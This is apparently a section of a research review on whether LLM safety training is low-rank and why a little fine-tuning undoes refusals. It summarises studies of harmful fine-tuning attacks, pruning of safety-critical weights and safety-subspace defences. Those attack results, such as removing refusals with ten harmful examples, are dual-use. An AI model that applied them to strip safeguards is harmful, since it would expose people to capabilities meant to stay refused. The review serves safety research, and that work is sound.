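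In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used LoRA with a rank of 8 to train three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 4,000 jailbreak prompts paired with safe answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate on one set of jailbreaks fell from 18.3% to 0.45%, nearly as low as the 0.05% after full fine-tuning. The model's score on a general knowledge test dropped by one point with LoRA, and from 54.5% to 9.3% with full fine-tuning. In the Qwen and Mistral models, 7% to 8% of the same jailbreaks still worked after LoRA, while full fine-tuning blocked almost all of them. A rank-8 update was therefore enough to provide most of full fine-tuning's protection against these jailbreaks, but not always all of it.

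The result doesn't hold for every model. When Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained a chat model with 1.5 billion parameters, LoRA gave a poor balance between safety and ordinary instruction following. They suggest that instruction following uses fewer directions than reasoning, so a safety update can damage it more easily. That explanation is less convincing because Mou and colleagues succeeded with larger chat models, which also had instruction following to preserve. Model size or the choice of data may matter more.

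### Does LoRA fall short of full fine-tuning?

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, cite two papers for their claim that LoRA "consistently underperforms" full fine-tuning on safety, but neither supports it. Huang and colleagues used only full fine-tuning, so their results contain no comparison with LoRA. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that LoRA was about as safe as full fine-tuning and better at preserving reasoning. If LoRA did consistently underperform on safety, low-rank updates might be missing something that safety needs.

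Wang and colleagues' experiments give the claim only limited support. They used LoRA with a rank of 16 to train three base models on conversations in which people had tried to draw out harmful answers. They also tested SAILS, their own version of LoRA, which has the same rank but starts its $B$ matrix from directions that respond differently to safe and unsafe text. These directions come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features.

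| Model | Safe answers, full fine-tuning | Safe answers, LoRA | Safe answers, SAILS | Harm score on new requests, full | Harm score on new requests, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 89.2% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 1.39 | 1.46 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 92.2% | 92.4% | 99.6% | 1.24 | 1.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.8% | 92.0% | 99.2% | 1.16 | 1.27 |

On requests similar to the training data, plain LoRA was within 1.6 percentage points of full fine-tuning and slightly better in one model. On a different set of harmful requests, it was somewhat worse in all three models, and it was also somewhat more vulnerable to automatically generated attacks. These gaps suggest that low-rank refusals may generalize a little less well.

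At the same rank as ordinary LoRA, SAILS had a higher safety rate than full fine-tuning in every model, so rank is unlikely to be the obstacle. Wang and colleagues argue that ordinary LoRA struggles to find the right directions because the activations mix safety with unrelated concepts. But their theorem is about a different method, which takes the difference between the average activations for safe and unsafe text and so finds only one direction of a larger safety subspace. LoRA doesn't use this difference, so the theorem doesn't explain its results. The experiment still shows that ordinary training can miss a good rank-16 update.

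### Which inputs the update acts on

Rank measures use only the singular values, but the effect of an update also depends on its inputs. For an activation vector $a$, the change in a layer's output has squared size

$$\lVert\Delta W a\rVert^2=\sum_i\sigma_i^2\,(v_i\cdot a)^2$$

where $v_i$ is the input direction for the singular value $\sigma_i$. An update can have many directions and still act through only a few of them on harmful requests, if those requests have activations that point along only a few.

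The safety updates that Jain and colleagues studied in small networks, using an artificial language, fit this description. They measured the response $\sigma_i(v_i\cdot a)$ of each of the 15 strongest directions of a last-layer update to different inputs. A few of these directions produced most of the response to unsafe inputs. Successful jailbreaks produced almost as little response as safe inputs, which helps explain why they got past the safety training.

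They also multiplied the whole update by a factor $\alpha$, making the weights $W+\alpha\,\Delta W$. Raising $\alpha$ above 1 made the network trained with supervised fine-tuning more resistant to jailbreaks and preserved its performance on safe inputs. This is evidence that the update causes the refusals, though it doesn't separate the effect of the strong directions from that of the tail.

Jain and colleagues found that the update's output directions were nearly at right angles to those of the original matrix, much more so than after ordinary instruction training. This fits the evidence from larger models that data affect the directions of an update more than its rank.

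However, the artificial language made a concentrated update likely because every unsafe input had the same one-token answer. The checks on Llama models compared base models with chat models, so the updates they measured also include everything the chat models learned besides safety.

### Does ordinary training find a low-rank update?

The LoRA experiments show that a low-rank update can be enough to teach refusal. Link 3 also requires that training without a rank limit produces a low-rank update. Xue and Mirzasoleiman fully fine-tuned the 14-billion-parameter model on DirectRefusal and measured the stable rank of the updates. It was between about 40 and 100 in most layers, even though a rank-one update had been enough on the same data. They describe these values as high and suggest that the extra directions cause the damage to reasoning.

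Compared with noise, the same values are low. The model's query matrices are 5,120×5,120, so by the formula above, random matrices of that shape have a stable rank of 1,280. The refusal update is therefore roughly 13 to 32 times more concentrated than noise in a matrix of this shape. The query matrices in Altaf's instruction run were about 8 times more concentrated than noise. The difference could come from the repetitive refusals, but also from the larger model or the different length of training. A matched run on harmless data would separate these causes, and Xue and Mirzasoleiman did not include one.

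Their theory gives one reason why full fine-tuning might use more directions than it needs. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs. The old task is to copy input 1 to output 1. The new task is to copy input 2 to output 2 and keep output 1 at zero. The original weights and the weights that fit the new task exactly are

$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^*=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

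Suppose that in the new data, input 2 has a variance of 1 and input 1 is just noise with a variance of 0.01. Full fine-tuning eventually reaches $W^*$ through a rank-two update, which learns the new task and forgets the old one. A rank-one update can't do both. It reduces the error most by learning the new task, which leaves the old one intact and the error at only 0.01.

Forgetting is slow in this example because gradient descent corrects each input at a speed proportional to its variance. When the model has learned 99% of the new task, its response on the old one has fallen only from 1 to about 0.955, and the update's stable rank is 1.002. Training that stops early can therefore produce a nearly rank-one update even in a single linear layer, where gradient descent has no low-rank bias. Altaf's code runs fit this pattern, since the stable rank in Qwen rose from 0.094 to 0.114 with about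 2.7 times as many steps and more data.

LoRA provides another test, because its update $BA$ is a product of two trainable matrices, and gradient descent can favour low rank in that setting. If this bias were strong, a LoRA update with a generous rank limit would leave many of its directions almost unused. Mou and colleagues tried limits from 4 to 20, and each time the number of non-negligible singular values equalled the limit, although the choice of rank made only a slight difference to performance. A few directions may still have dominated, but training didn't reduce the update to the lowest rank that would have sufficed.

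Mou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that LoRA places safety in a separate low-rank subspace. The subspace is low-rank because they limited the rank of the update. To support the claim that it is separate, they compare the update's input directions with the strongest input directions of the original weights. The largest cosine similarities were typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 for full fine-tuning.

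This comparison needs a noise baseline too. If we picked eight random directions for each weight matrix of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the largest similarity in the model would be about 0.06. LoRA also starts with a random $A$, which determines the input directions of the update, so much of the separation may be left over from initialization. Initialization probably isn't the whole explanation, since LoRA updates for finance and code overlapped more with the original weights than the safety update did.

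Labunets studied ordinary training on refusals, with no rank limit, but measured changes in activations rather than weights. In OLMo 2 1B, a single training step towards a refusal shifted the activations in nearly the same way for each of 60 prompts. The matrix of shifts had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, mostly because all the prompts share an average shift. In one middle layer, the strongest direction had a cosine similarity of 0.96 with that average. As with the refusal direction, we can't infer the rank of the weight update from this result.

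Perin and colleagues report a recovery rank of six for Llama-2-7B. This result comes closer to supporting link 3 because they obtained it by truncating an update trained without a rank limit. It suggests that the strongest directions can account for most of the refusal behaviour even when the full update has a long tail of weaker ones.

### How much of link 3 survives?

Link 3 is false if it means that ordinary safety training changes the weights along only a handful of directions. A weaker version is probably true, in which a few strong directions stand out from many weaker ones and account for much of the model's refusal behavior. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia also produces a few strong directions, so their presence can't explain why refusal would be easier to undo than anything else a model learns in fine-tuning.

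The cause is also unsettled. When the training data are repetitive, refusal needs few directions, so a short run of ordinary training can produce a concentrated update even if gradient descent doesn't favor low rank. Fully fine-tuning separate copies of the same starting model on varied refusals, repetitive refusals, and equally repetitive harmless answers would show how much of the concentration comes from repetition. Attributing the rest to gradient descent would still require the comparison with the nearest solution.

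## How little fine-tuning does it take to undo safety training?

Links 4 and 5 start from the observation that a little further training can undo refusal. This is true of many models, but how much training it takes and how much refusal survives both vary widely.

### The first results

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service and trained Llama-2-7b-Chat directly. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of answers that scored 5. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of ordinary instructions with answers.

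| Training data | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% | 88.8% | 0.3% | 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% | 91.8% | 0.3% | 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Fine-tuning on harmful examples removed most of the refusals, while fine-tuning on harmless data removed only some. Training on ten harmful examples took five gradient steps for Llama 2 and cost less than $0.20 for GPT-3.5. Another ten examples contained nothing explicitly harmful but taught the models to put obedience first. Training on these raised the rate of harmful responses to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 and 72.1% for Llama 2, so a fine-tuning service can't protect a model just by screening the data for harmful text.

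Adding refusals to the training data helped but did not fully restore safety. When Qi and colleagues mixed 100 safe examples with the 100 harmful ones, GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses was 23.0%, compared with 91.8% without the safe examples.

*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) summarises two later attacks that also worked on larger models. One cut the refusal rate from 100% to about 1% in Llama 2 chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. The other removed GPT-4's safeguards with 340 examples. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them, and providers may have changed their services since, so we can't tell from these figures how vulnerable today's fine-tuning services are.

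### Harmless data and newer models

Recent studies of harmless fine-tuning have found more mixed results. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to generate 1,000 harmless training examples in English and translate them into eight other languages. They used LoRA to train six models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters for one epoch (one pass through the data). The table shows how often three of the models complied with the 440 harmful English requests in SORRY-Bench.

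| Model | Before | Trained in English | Trained in Portuguese | Trained in Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 30.2% | 65.5% | 72.0% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.5% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.2% | 69.8% | 72.5% | 36.5% |

The same English data more than doubled compliance in Gemma, barely changed it in Llama and lowered it in Qwen. Qwen also answered fewer harmless requests, a sign that training had damaged the model in general, so its lower compliance probably doesn't mean that it became safer.

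After training on the English data, Gemma 3 4B complied with harmful requests in English about as often as before. But the version trained in Portuguese complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as the original model, which a test in English alone would have missed. In a smaller check on models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B complied more often in English after training, while the Qwen models complied less often.

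Safety also held up fairly well in Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They chose the training settings that gave the best accuracy on the new task, as a developer would, and tested each model on 1,840 harmful requests. After training on maths or science, the share of harmful answers changed by less than two percentage points in Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In Qwen3 4B, the share fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after maths and to 14.2% after science.

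Part of the difference from the 2023 results may come from when training stopped. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that safety generally worsened in the first two epochs and recovered later, while Qi and colleagues trained on harmless data for only one epoch. But more training doesn't reliably help. In Fraser and colleagues' experiments with Alpaca and Dolly, compliance with harmful requests stayed high or kept rising over five epochs.

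Qi and colleagues found that higher learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage to safety. *DataRx* (2026) suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk because they used low learning rates and models with strong initial safety. A Mistral model with weaker safety training lost much of its safety even at a low rate. Developers have a reason to use higher rates, since these usually gave better accuracy on the new task.

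A very low rate of harmful answers before fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that a model will stay safe afterwards. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) used DPO to teach safety to a Mistral chat model that had little safety training. Its rate of harmful answers on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, was 0.06% after DPO and 75.4% after further training on Alpaca. For a Vicuna model put through the same two steps, the rate rose from 7.6% to 48.5%. These research models had much less safety training than most commercial models, which might not show increases of the same size.

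To test whether training itself causes the damage, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, using either the original answers or answers from the model itself. Training on the model's own answers did far less harm, which suggests that the damage depends on how much the model must change to fit the new data. The linear model of fine-tuning predicts this, because answers that the language model already gives require almost no correction.

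### Misaligning and realigning

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, compared six ways of undoing safety training in four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. LoRA fine-tuning on only 13 harmful examples caused a large rise in unsafe answers from Llama 3.1, GLM-4 and Mistral. Gemma 2 resisted LoRA and the other supervised methods even with 390 examples. The only method that worked well on it was ORPO, which trains a model to imitate the preferred answer and to rank it above the rejected one.

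The attacks left most of the models' other abilities intact. The four models' average score on tests of knowledge, maths and reasoning fell from 74.7 to 73.6 with ORPO and to 68.5 with LoRA.

The researchers then tried to restore safety in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. DPO generally worked best, but it noticeably reduced Llama's other abilities. Retraining Gemma for safety with LoRA or ORPO made it less safe in cases where the attack had failed. The researchers also attacked and repaired Llama 3.1 five times in a row. In later rounds, it gave fewer unsafe answers after an attack than in earlier rounds, but more after a repair.

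Zhang and colleagues describe an asymmetry between attack and defence, mainly in which method works best for each. The two also used different kinds of data. The attack data paired openly harmful answers with near-identical refusals, which gives a clear training signal, while the repair data only marked one of two varied answers as safer. Restoring safety may have been harder partly because the repair data gave a less clear signal.

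Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue more directly that alignment is easier to undo than to instil. They say models tend to return to the behaviour they learned in pretraining because pretraining uses far more data than alignment. According to the summary of their experiments in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), training a model to reverse its alignment consistently gave a lower loss than training it to become aligned. But loss is an indirect measure of difficulty, since it also depends on how predictable the training text is. If the amount of pretraining data is the cause, other behaviour learned late in training should also be fragile.

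### What the safety scores measure

The simplest way to score safety is to search each answer for phrases such as "I can't help with that". This misses safe answers that use other words, and it counts an answer as safe if the model apologises and then helps anyway. It works especially badly for some newer models, such as GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI trained to give safe answers where possible instead of simply refusing (*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, 2025). A fall in that model's refusal rate would not necessarily mean it had become less safe.

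Most recent studies use another language model to judge whether answers are harmful, and these judges make mistakes. After Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice science questions, it replied to almost everything with a single letter. The judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe, so the model's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 27.0% to 48.7%.

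Judges can also disagree about whether safety has improved. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues scored answers to AdvBench requests from an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B and from a version they had trained on fixed refusals.

| Measure | Uncensored | Trained on fixed refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe according to Llama Guard | 92.5% | 44.6% |
| Contains specific harmful detail | 27.5% | 23.5% |
| StrongREJECT score (higher is more harmful) | 0.261 | 0.290 |

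Refusal training halved the harm by the first measure, made a small difference by the second, and made the model slightly worse by the third. Most of the uncensored model's answers broke the rules without giving much usable detail, so refusals can change a lot with little change in practical danger. Fraser and colleagues found something similar for hate speech. After fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama complied more often, but the average toxicity of its output changed little. In Mistral, both compliance and toxicity rose.

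The choice of test questions can also reverse a result. After training on maths, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on SORRY-Bench, but more often on a set of requests with clearly harmful intent. Results also vary with the random seed. When Fraser and colleagues trained the same model on the same data with five different seeds, compliance ranged from 73% to 82% in the most extreme case.

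These problems can't explain a jump from 2% to 89%, so the main result for adversarial fine-tuning holds. They matter much more for fine-tuning on harmless data, where many of the reported changes are only a few percentage points.

These scores don't measure how dangerous a model could become. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, fine-tuned OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It still did worse than OpenAI's o3 on tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either area. Removing refusals mostly gives access to what a model can already do, so removing them from a more capable model would matter more.

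### Is safety more fragile than other skills?

If fine-tuning erases everything a model learned late in training, refusal's fragility needs no special explanation. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful comparison. It trained seven chat models with up to 80 billion parameters on mixtures of general data and legal or medical data, then measured how far refusal and many other behaviours had declined relative to the original models.

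In the legal runs with DPO, refusal of unsafe requests was one of the more fragile behaviours, but not the most fragile. Refusal fell by 7.1% in the Llama models and 1.1% in the Qwen models. Llama's reasoning score fell by only 1.2%, but performance in other languages fell by about 9% in some models, and answers became up to 6.7% shorter.

Supervised fine-tuning did more damage overall, including to skills unrelated to safety. In the Llama models, instruction following fell by 13.5% and consistency across a conversation by 16.6%. The Gemma models refused incomplete requests much more often (compliance fell by 54.9%), so ordinary fine-tuning can add refusals as well as remove them.

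This comparison is only a rough control. A 7% fall in refusals is not equivalent to a 7% fall in answer length, and the model may have learned to give shorter answers from the new data rather than forgotten how to give longer ones. Performance in other languages is also a weak comparison because it comes largely from pretraining. Instruction following and consistency in conversation are better comparisons because models learn much of both in post-training. Their decline suggests that behaviour learned late in training is often fragile.

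*Spectral Unforgetting* (2026) provides further evidence of a shared cause. Its repair method removes the part of a fine-tuning update that looks like noise, using a cutoff chosen without safety data. This restored some of the general abilities that fine-tuning had damaged and, in Llama, some of the lost safety. In one of the models, though, fine-tuning had raised refusal of harmful requests to 100% and refusal of safe ones from 2.8% to 15.6%, so the damage isn't always a loss of refusals.

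A proper control would teach a model a harmless habit as narrow as refusal, using the same number of examples, and then compare how quickly further training erases the two. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues did the first half of this test by training a model to answer harmful requests with either a fixed refusal or a fixed, unrelated sentence. The model learned both almost perfectly within about 100 steps. If further training erased both at the same speed, refusal would be fragile because it is a narrow, fixed response, not because it is related to safety.

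## Is safety lost because it sits in a few directions?

Link 4 is the claim that behaviour that sits in few directions is easy to undo. The best case for it comes from the example below of a single linear layer, which illustrates how rank could matter but does not model a real network.

### One shared response or four separate ones

Suppose a layer receives four unsafe inputs at right angles to one another: (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on. Safety training adds a response of size 1 to each. In one version of the layer, all four inputs produce the same output, as they might if every refusal were alike. In the other version, each input has an output of its own. The two updates are

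$$\Delta W_{\text{shared}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta W_{\text{separate}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The shared update has rank 1 and the separate update has rank 4. Both have size 2 and respond equally strongly to each unsafe input, so any difference in durability must come from rank.

An attacker now trains each layer on one example. The input is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the average of the four unsafe inputs rescaled to length 1. The target is the layer's output from before safety training. Gradient descent makes the smallest change that fits the example, as in the earlier linear examples.

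The layer with the shared output has a safety response of 2 on this input. Removing that response changes the weights by −2 times the input, or (−1, −1, −1, −1), which cancels the whole safety update. The layer with separate outputs has a response of 0.5 in each of its four outputs. Removing those responses lowers every entry of the matrix by 0.25, so each unsafe input keeps 75% of its own response.

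With $k$ unsafe inputs, one such example removes all of each response in the shared case but only $1/k$ of each response in the separate case. Completely removing a rank-$k$ update requires at least $k$ independent examples, because $n$ examples can change a linear layer only by a matrix of rank at most $n$.

This offers little protection in practice. The refusal updates that Xue and Mirzasoleiman measured had a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers, and an attacker can easily collect a few hundred examples. Each token in a language model can also add one to the rank of the change, so ten 100-token answers could in principle supply up to 1,000 directions.

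The attack also depends on the choice of input. If the input is (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), the shared layer's responses cancel out, so its output is already correct and training doesn't change the layer. The layer with separate outputs again loses 25% of each response. Averaged over all 16 combinations of signs, both layers lose 25%. Low rank makes the worst case worse without changing the average, so link 4 depends on whether training on real fine-tuning data weakens the response that refusals share.

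### Freezing the weights that matter most

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that matter for refusals but not for ordinary tasks. They studied Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Removing fewer than 3% of the weights made the smaller model comply with nearly all harmful requests, while its average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, down from 58%. Removing about 2.5% of the directions in each weight matrix also greatly weakened refusal.

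The ordinary tests are multiple-choice, and random guessing would score about 37.5% on average, so an accuracy just above 50% means the model also lost a fair part of its ability. But in one version with directions removed, accuracy stayed at 58% while compliance with plain harmful requests rose to 71%.

These small sets exclude everything that refusal shares with other skills. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important for refusal, accuracy fell to about 35%, no better than guessing. Removing only the most important safety direction from each matrix lowered it to 38%. Much of what refusal depends on therefore also supports ordinary language.

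Removing the weights shows that refusal depends on them, but link 4 also requires that fine-tuning undoes refusal by changing them. To test this, Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores and fine-tuned the rest of the 7-billion-parameter model on harmless Alpaca examples. The table shows the attack success rate.

| Share of all weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
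|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 29% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing nearly half of the model had no visible effect once fine-tuning used 50 examples. If fine-tuning removed refusal mainly by overwriting a critical 3% of the weights, freezing should have done a lot to preserve refusal. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning creates new pathways around the original safety mechanism.

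The test has two weaknesses. Frozen weights can still produce different outputs when earlier layers change their inputs. The success rate also counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase, so it may overstate the harm. Even with these weaknesses, the result doesn't look like support for link 4, since freezing was supposed to preserve the refusals and they disappeared.

### Is refusal unusually sensitive?

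One direction can involve every weight, so a small set of directions is not necessarily a small set of weights. The Fisher matrix, which measures sensitivity to small weight changes, can detect such directions. Guo and colleagues estimated it for refusals to 100 harmful requests and for correct answers to 100 science questions. In their baseline model, the strongest directions accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science. They also estimated the rank by counting the eigenvalues above a threshold, which gave 8 for safety and 11 for science.

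With one gradient per example, 100 examples can't give an estimated rank above 100, so the method partly explains the low values. The comparison between the two tasks is more informative, but refusals are more repetitive than science answers, and that alone could make the refusal gradients more alike, as in Labunets's experiments.

The difference in rank is also much smaller than the difference in fragility. After safety training, two versions of Llama 3.1 8B complied with none of the harmful test requests. After full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, they complied with 60% and 86% of them. The same procedure lowered science accuracy from 91% to 77% in a separate Llama model trained on science questions.

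Science is a weak control because the model already scored 93% before the extra science training. Guo and colleagues' test on news articles is a better one because their Qwen model did learn something new. Training raised its score from 32.1 to 39.4, and the 100 Alpaca examples lowered it only to 37.9, so it kept about four-fifths of the gain. The Llama model gained 1.6 points from the news training and then lost 6.4. Of the two, only the Qwen result suggests that refusal may be more fragile than other recently learned material.

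Fine-tuning also increased the model's sensitivity in the last layer's MLP output matrix, by 11.2-fold for refusals and 1.2-fold for science. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning disrupts the late "routing" that turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal.

The rise in sensitivity could instead be a result of the model losing its tendency to refuse. The estimate uses gradients towards a refusal, which are usually larger when the model is less likely to refuse. The same effect could explain why safety training reduced sensitivity about a hundredfold in most layers. It doesn't explain why, after fine-tuning, sensitivity rose only in the final layers and kept falling in the middle ones, so the location of the rise may still be meaningful.

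In a causal test, Guo and colleagues copied activations at the first answer token from the safe model into the fine-tuned one. Copying the final layer's activations restored 97% of the lead that refusal words had over compliant ones. But final-layer activations almost completely determine the next token, so the test would give a similar result for nearly any behaviour.

Their layer-by-layer readings are more useful. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliant words rose earlier and overtook it. Fine-tuning seems to have outweighed the refusal signal without erasing it, which fits poorly with the idea that it cancels the few directions that encode refusal.

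Guo and colleagues also tested whether the choice of harmless data matters by selecting the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients were least like those of harmful training data. In one safety-trained Llama model, this lowered the attack success rate from 83% to 54%. A different selection method lowered the rate less, and raised it in one model. Overlap with harmful data therefore seems to explain some of the damage, but far from all of it.

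### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

Several defences depend on a stronger version of the low-rank idea, that safety has its own subspace which developers can protect or repair. *LSSF* (2026) reports a low-rank safety subspace that stays stable during fine-tuning and is separate from general abilities. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also builds its defence around a safety-sensitive subspace.

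In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. They subtracted each base model's weights from those of its chat version and took the top singular directions of the difference as the candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the chat models on either 20,000 maths problems or 4,000 harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update in the candidate subspace.

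As controls, they used the same number of directions, either drawn at random from the alignment update or taken from a random matrix. They measured accuracy on school maths problems and had GPT-4o-mini score the harmfulness of answers from 1 to 5.

The new updates were not concentrated in the candidate subspace. For both maths and harmful training, the share of an update's squared size inside the subspace rose in proportion to the number of directions, as it did in the controls. If harmful fine-tuning worked mainly by reversing the top alignment directions, its update should have been concentrated there.

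The top directions had a larger effect for their size. For example, harmful training raised the harmfulness score of Llama 2 7B from 1.74 to 3.41. The part of the update in the top quarter of directions raised it to 2.34, which is 36% of the full increase. The table gives the same calculation for all five models, with the random matrix as the control.

| Model | Maths gain, top quarter | Maths gain, random quarter | Harm increase, top quarter | Harm increase, random quarter |
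|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 35% | 17% | 39% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 40% | 30% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 43% | 21% | 46% | 19% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 27% | 18% | 35% | 4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 14% | 32% | 12% |

In four of the five models, the top directions carried more of both maths ability and harmful behaviour than random ones did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly affect behaviour in general and are not specific to safety. But in most models the top directions' advantage over random ones was clearly larger for harm than for maths, so safety may still be somewhat concentrated in them. The maths percentages are rough, because some rest on a difference of only one or two points in accuracy.

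Even so, the top 1% of directions in Llama 2 7B, about 40 in a typical matrix, raised harmfulness only from 1.74 to 1.81, which is 4% of the full increase. Perin and colleagues needed only six directions to reproduce the safety score of an aligned Llama 2 7B, so the directions that are enough to produce refusal may not be where fine-tuning does most of its damage. But parts of an update can depend on one another, so the effect of the top 1% alone may understate its role in the full update.

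Ponkshe and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to what a defence would have to do. They fine-tuned the chat models on a mixture of 80% maths problems and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the update that lay in the candidate subspace. Harmfulness and maths ability fell together, whereas with a separate safety subspace only harmfulness should have fallen. Removing the top alignment directions reduced maths ability more than removing random ones did, and it reduced harmfulness no faster.

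They also compared the main directions of different updates. All the pairs overlapped more than chance would predict, and in the chat models the strongest overlap was between the maths and harmful updates, not the alignment and harmful ones. This is evidence against a separate safety subspace. It also suggests that when harmless training damages safety, it does so partly by changing many of the directions that safety training also changed.

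The projections in these experiments sort an update by its output directions and ignore which inputs it responds to. If maths training and harmful training changed the same output for different inputs, the two changes would look identical in an output-side projection, but an input-side projection could separate them. This matters because Jain and colleagues found that safety updates acted strongly on unsafe inputs and hardly at all on safe ones.

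The alignment update also contains everything else the chat models learned in post-training. To isolate safety, Ponkshe and colleagues trained some base models only on safe answers, and found the same pattern. But the resulting Llama 2 7B had learned little safety for them to locate, since it still scored 3.54 for harmfulness, compared with 4.27 for the base model and 1.74 for the chat model.

*Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) cites evidence for both safety-critical regions and entangled subspaces. These findings can be compatible. Wei and colleagues found a small set of weights that mostly affected safety, but only after excluding the larger set that refusal shares with other skills. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that a refusal direction can control a particular model, but such a direction need not define a subspace that stays the same through further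 training.

### How training could bend towards sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues set out exact conditions for their argument that curvature can bend harmless training into the directions to which safety is sensitive. Let $F$ be the Fisher matrix for safe behaviour, $P$ the projection onto its $d$ most sensitive directions, $g$ the gradient of the new task's loss, and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. Their "alignment instability condition" has three parts:

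1. **Low-rank sensitivity:** the top $d$ eigenvalues of $F$ are all at least $\lambda$, and the rest add up to no more than a small number $\varepsilon$.
2. **Initial orthogonality:** training starts almost at right angles to the sensitive directions, so $\lVert Pg\rVert\le\varepsilon$.
3. **Curvature coupling:** the new task's gradient turns towards those directions as training proceeds, so $\lVert F^{1/2}PHg\rVert\ge\gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

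After a short training time $t$, gradient flow has changed the weights by approximately

$$\Delta\theta\approx -t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}Hg$$

The $t$ term moves the parameters very little along the sensitive directions, because $Pg$ is close to zero. The $t^2$ term does move them along those directions, so the drift there grows as $t^2$. Damage to safety is approximately $\tfrac12\Delta\theta^\top F\Delta\theta$, which is quadratic in the drift, so it grows as $t^4$. If $\varepsilon$ is small enough to ignore, the damage is at least about $\gamma^2t^4/8$.

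For example, suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, that both start at zero. Damage to safety is proportional to $a^2$, and the new task has the loss $-b-ab$. At first, changing $a$ doesn't affect the new task's loss, so training moves only $b$. Once $b$ is positive, raising $a$ also lowers the loss, so training raises $a$ too. For small training times $t$, $b$ is about $t$ and $a$ is about $t^2/2$. Doubling the training time therefore makes the change in $a$ about four times as large and the damage to safety about 16 times as large.

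A defence that checks only the first step would detect no problem in this example. Blocking changes to $a$ at every step would work here, but Springer and colleagues point out that the sensitive directions can rotate as a real model trains, so the defence would have to keep finding them.

The theory gives little support to the idea that low rank causes fragility. It assumes low-rank sensitivity rather than deriving it from gradient descent. Its bound on damage depends on how sharp the sensitive directions are and how strongly the new task pulls towards them, but does not include their number, $d$. A small $d$ mainly makes it more plausible that training starts at right angles to these directions. The same argument would apply to any skill that met the three conditions.

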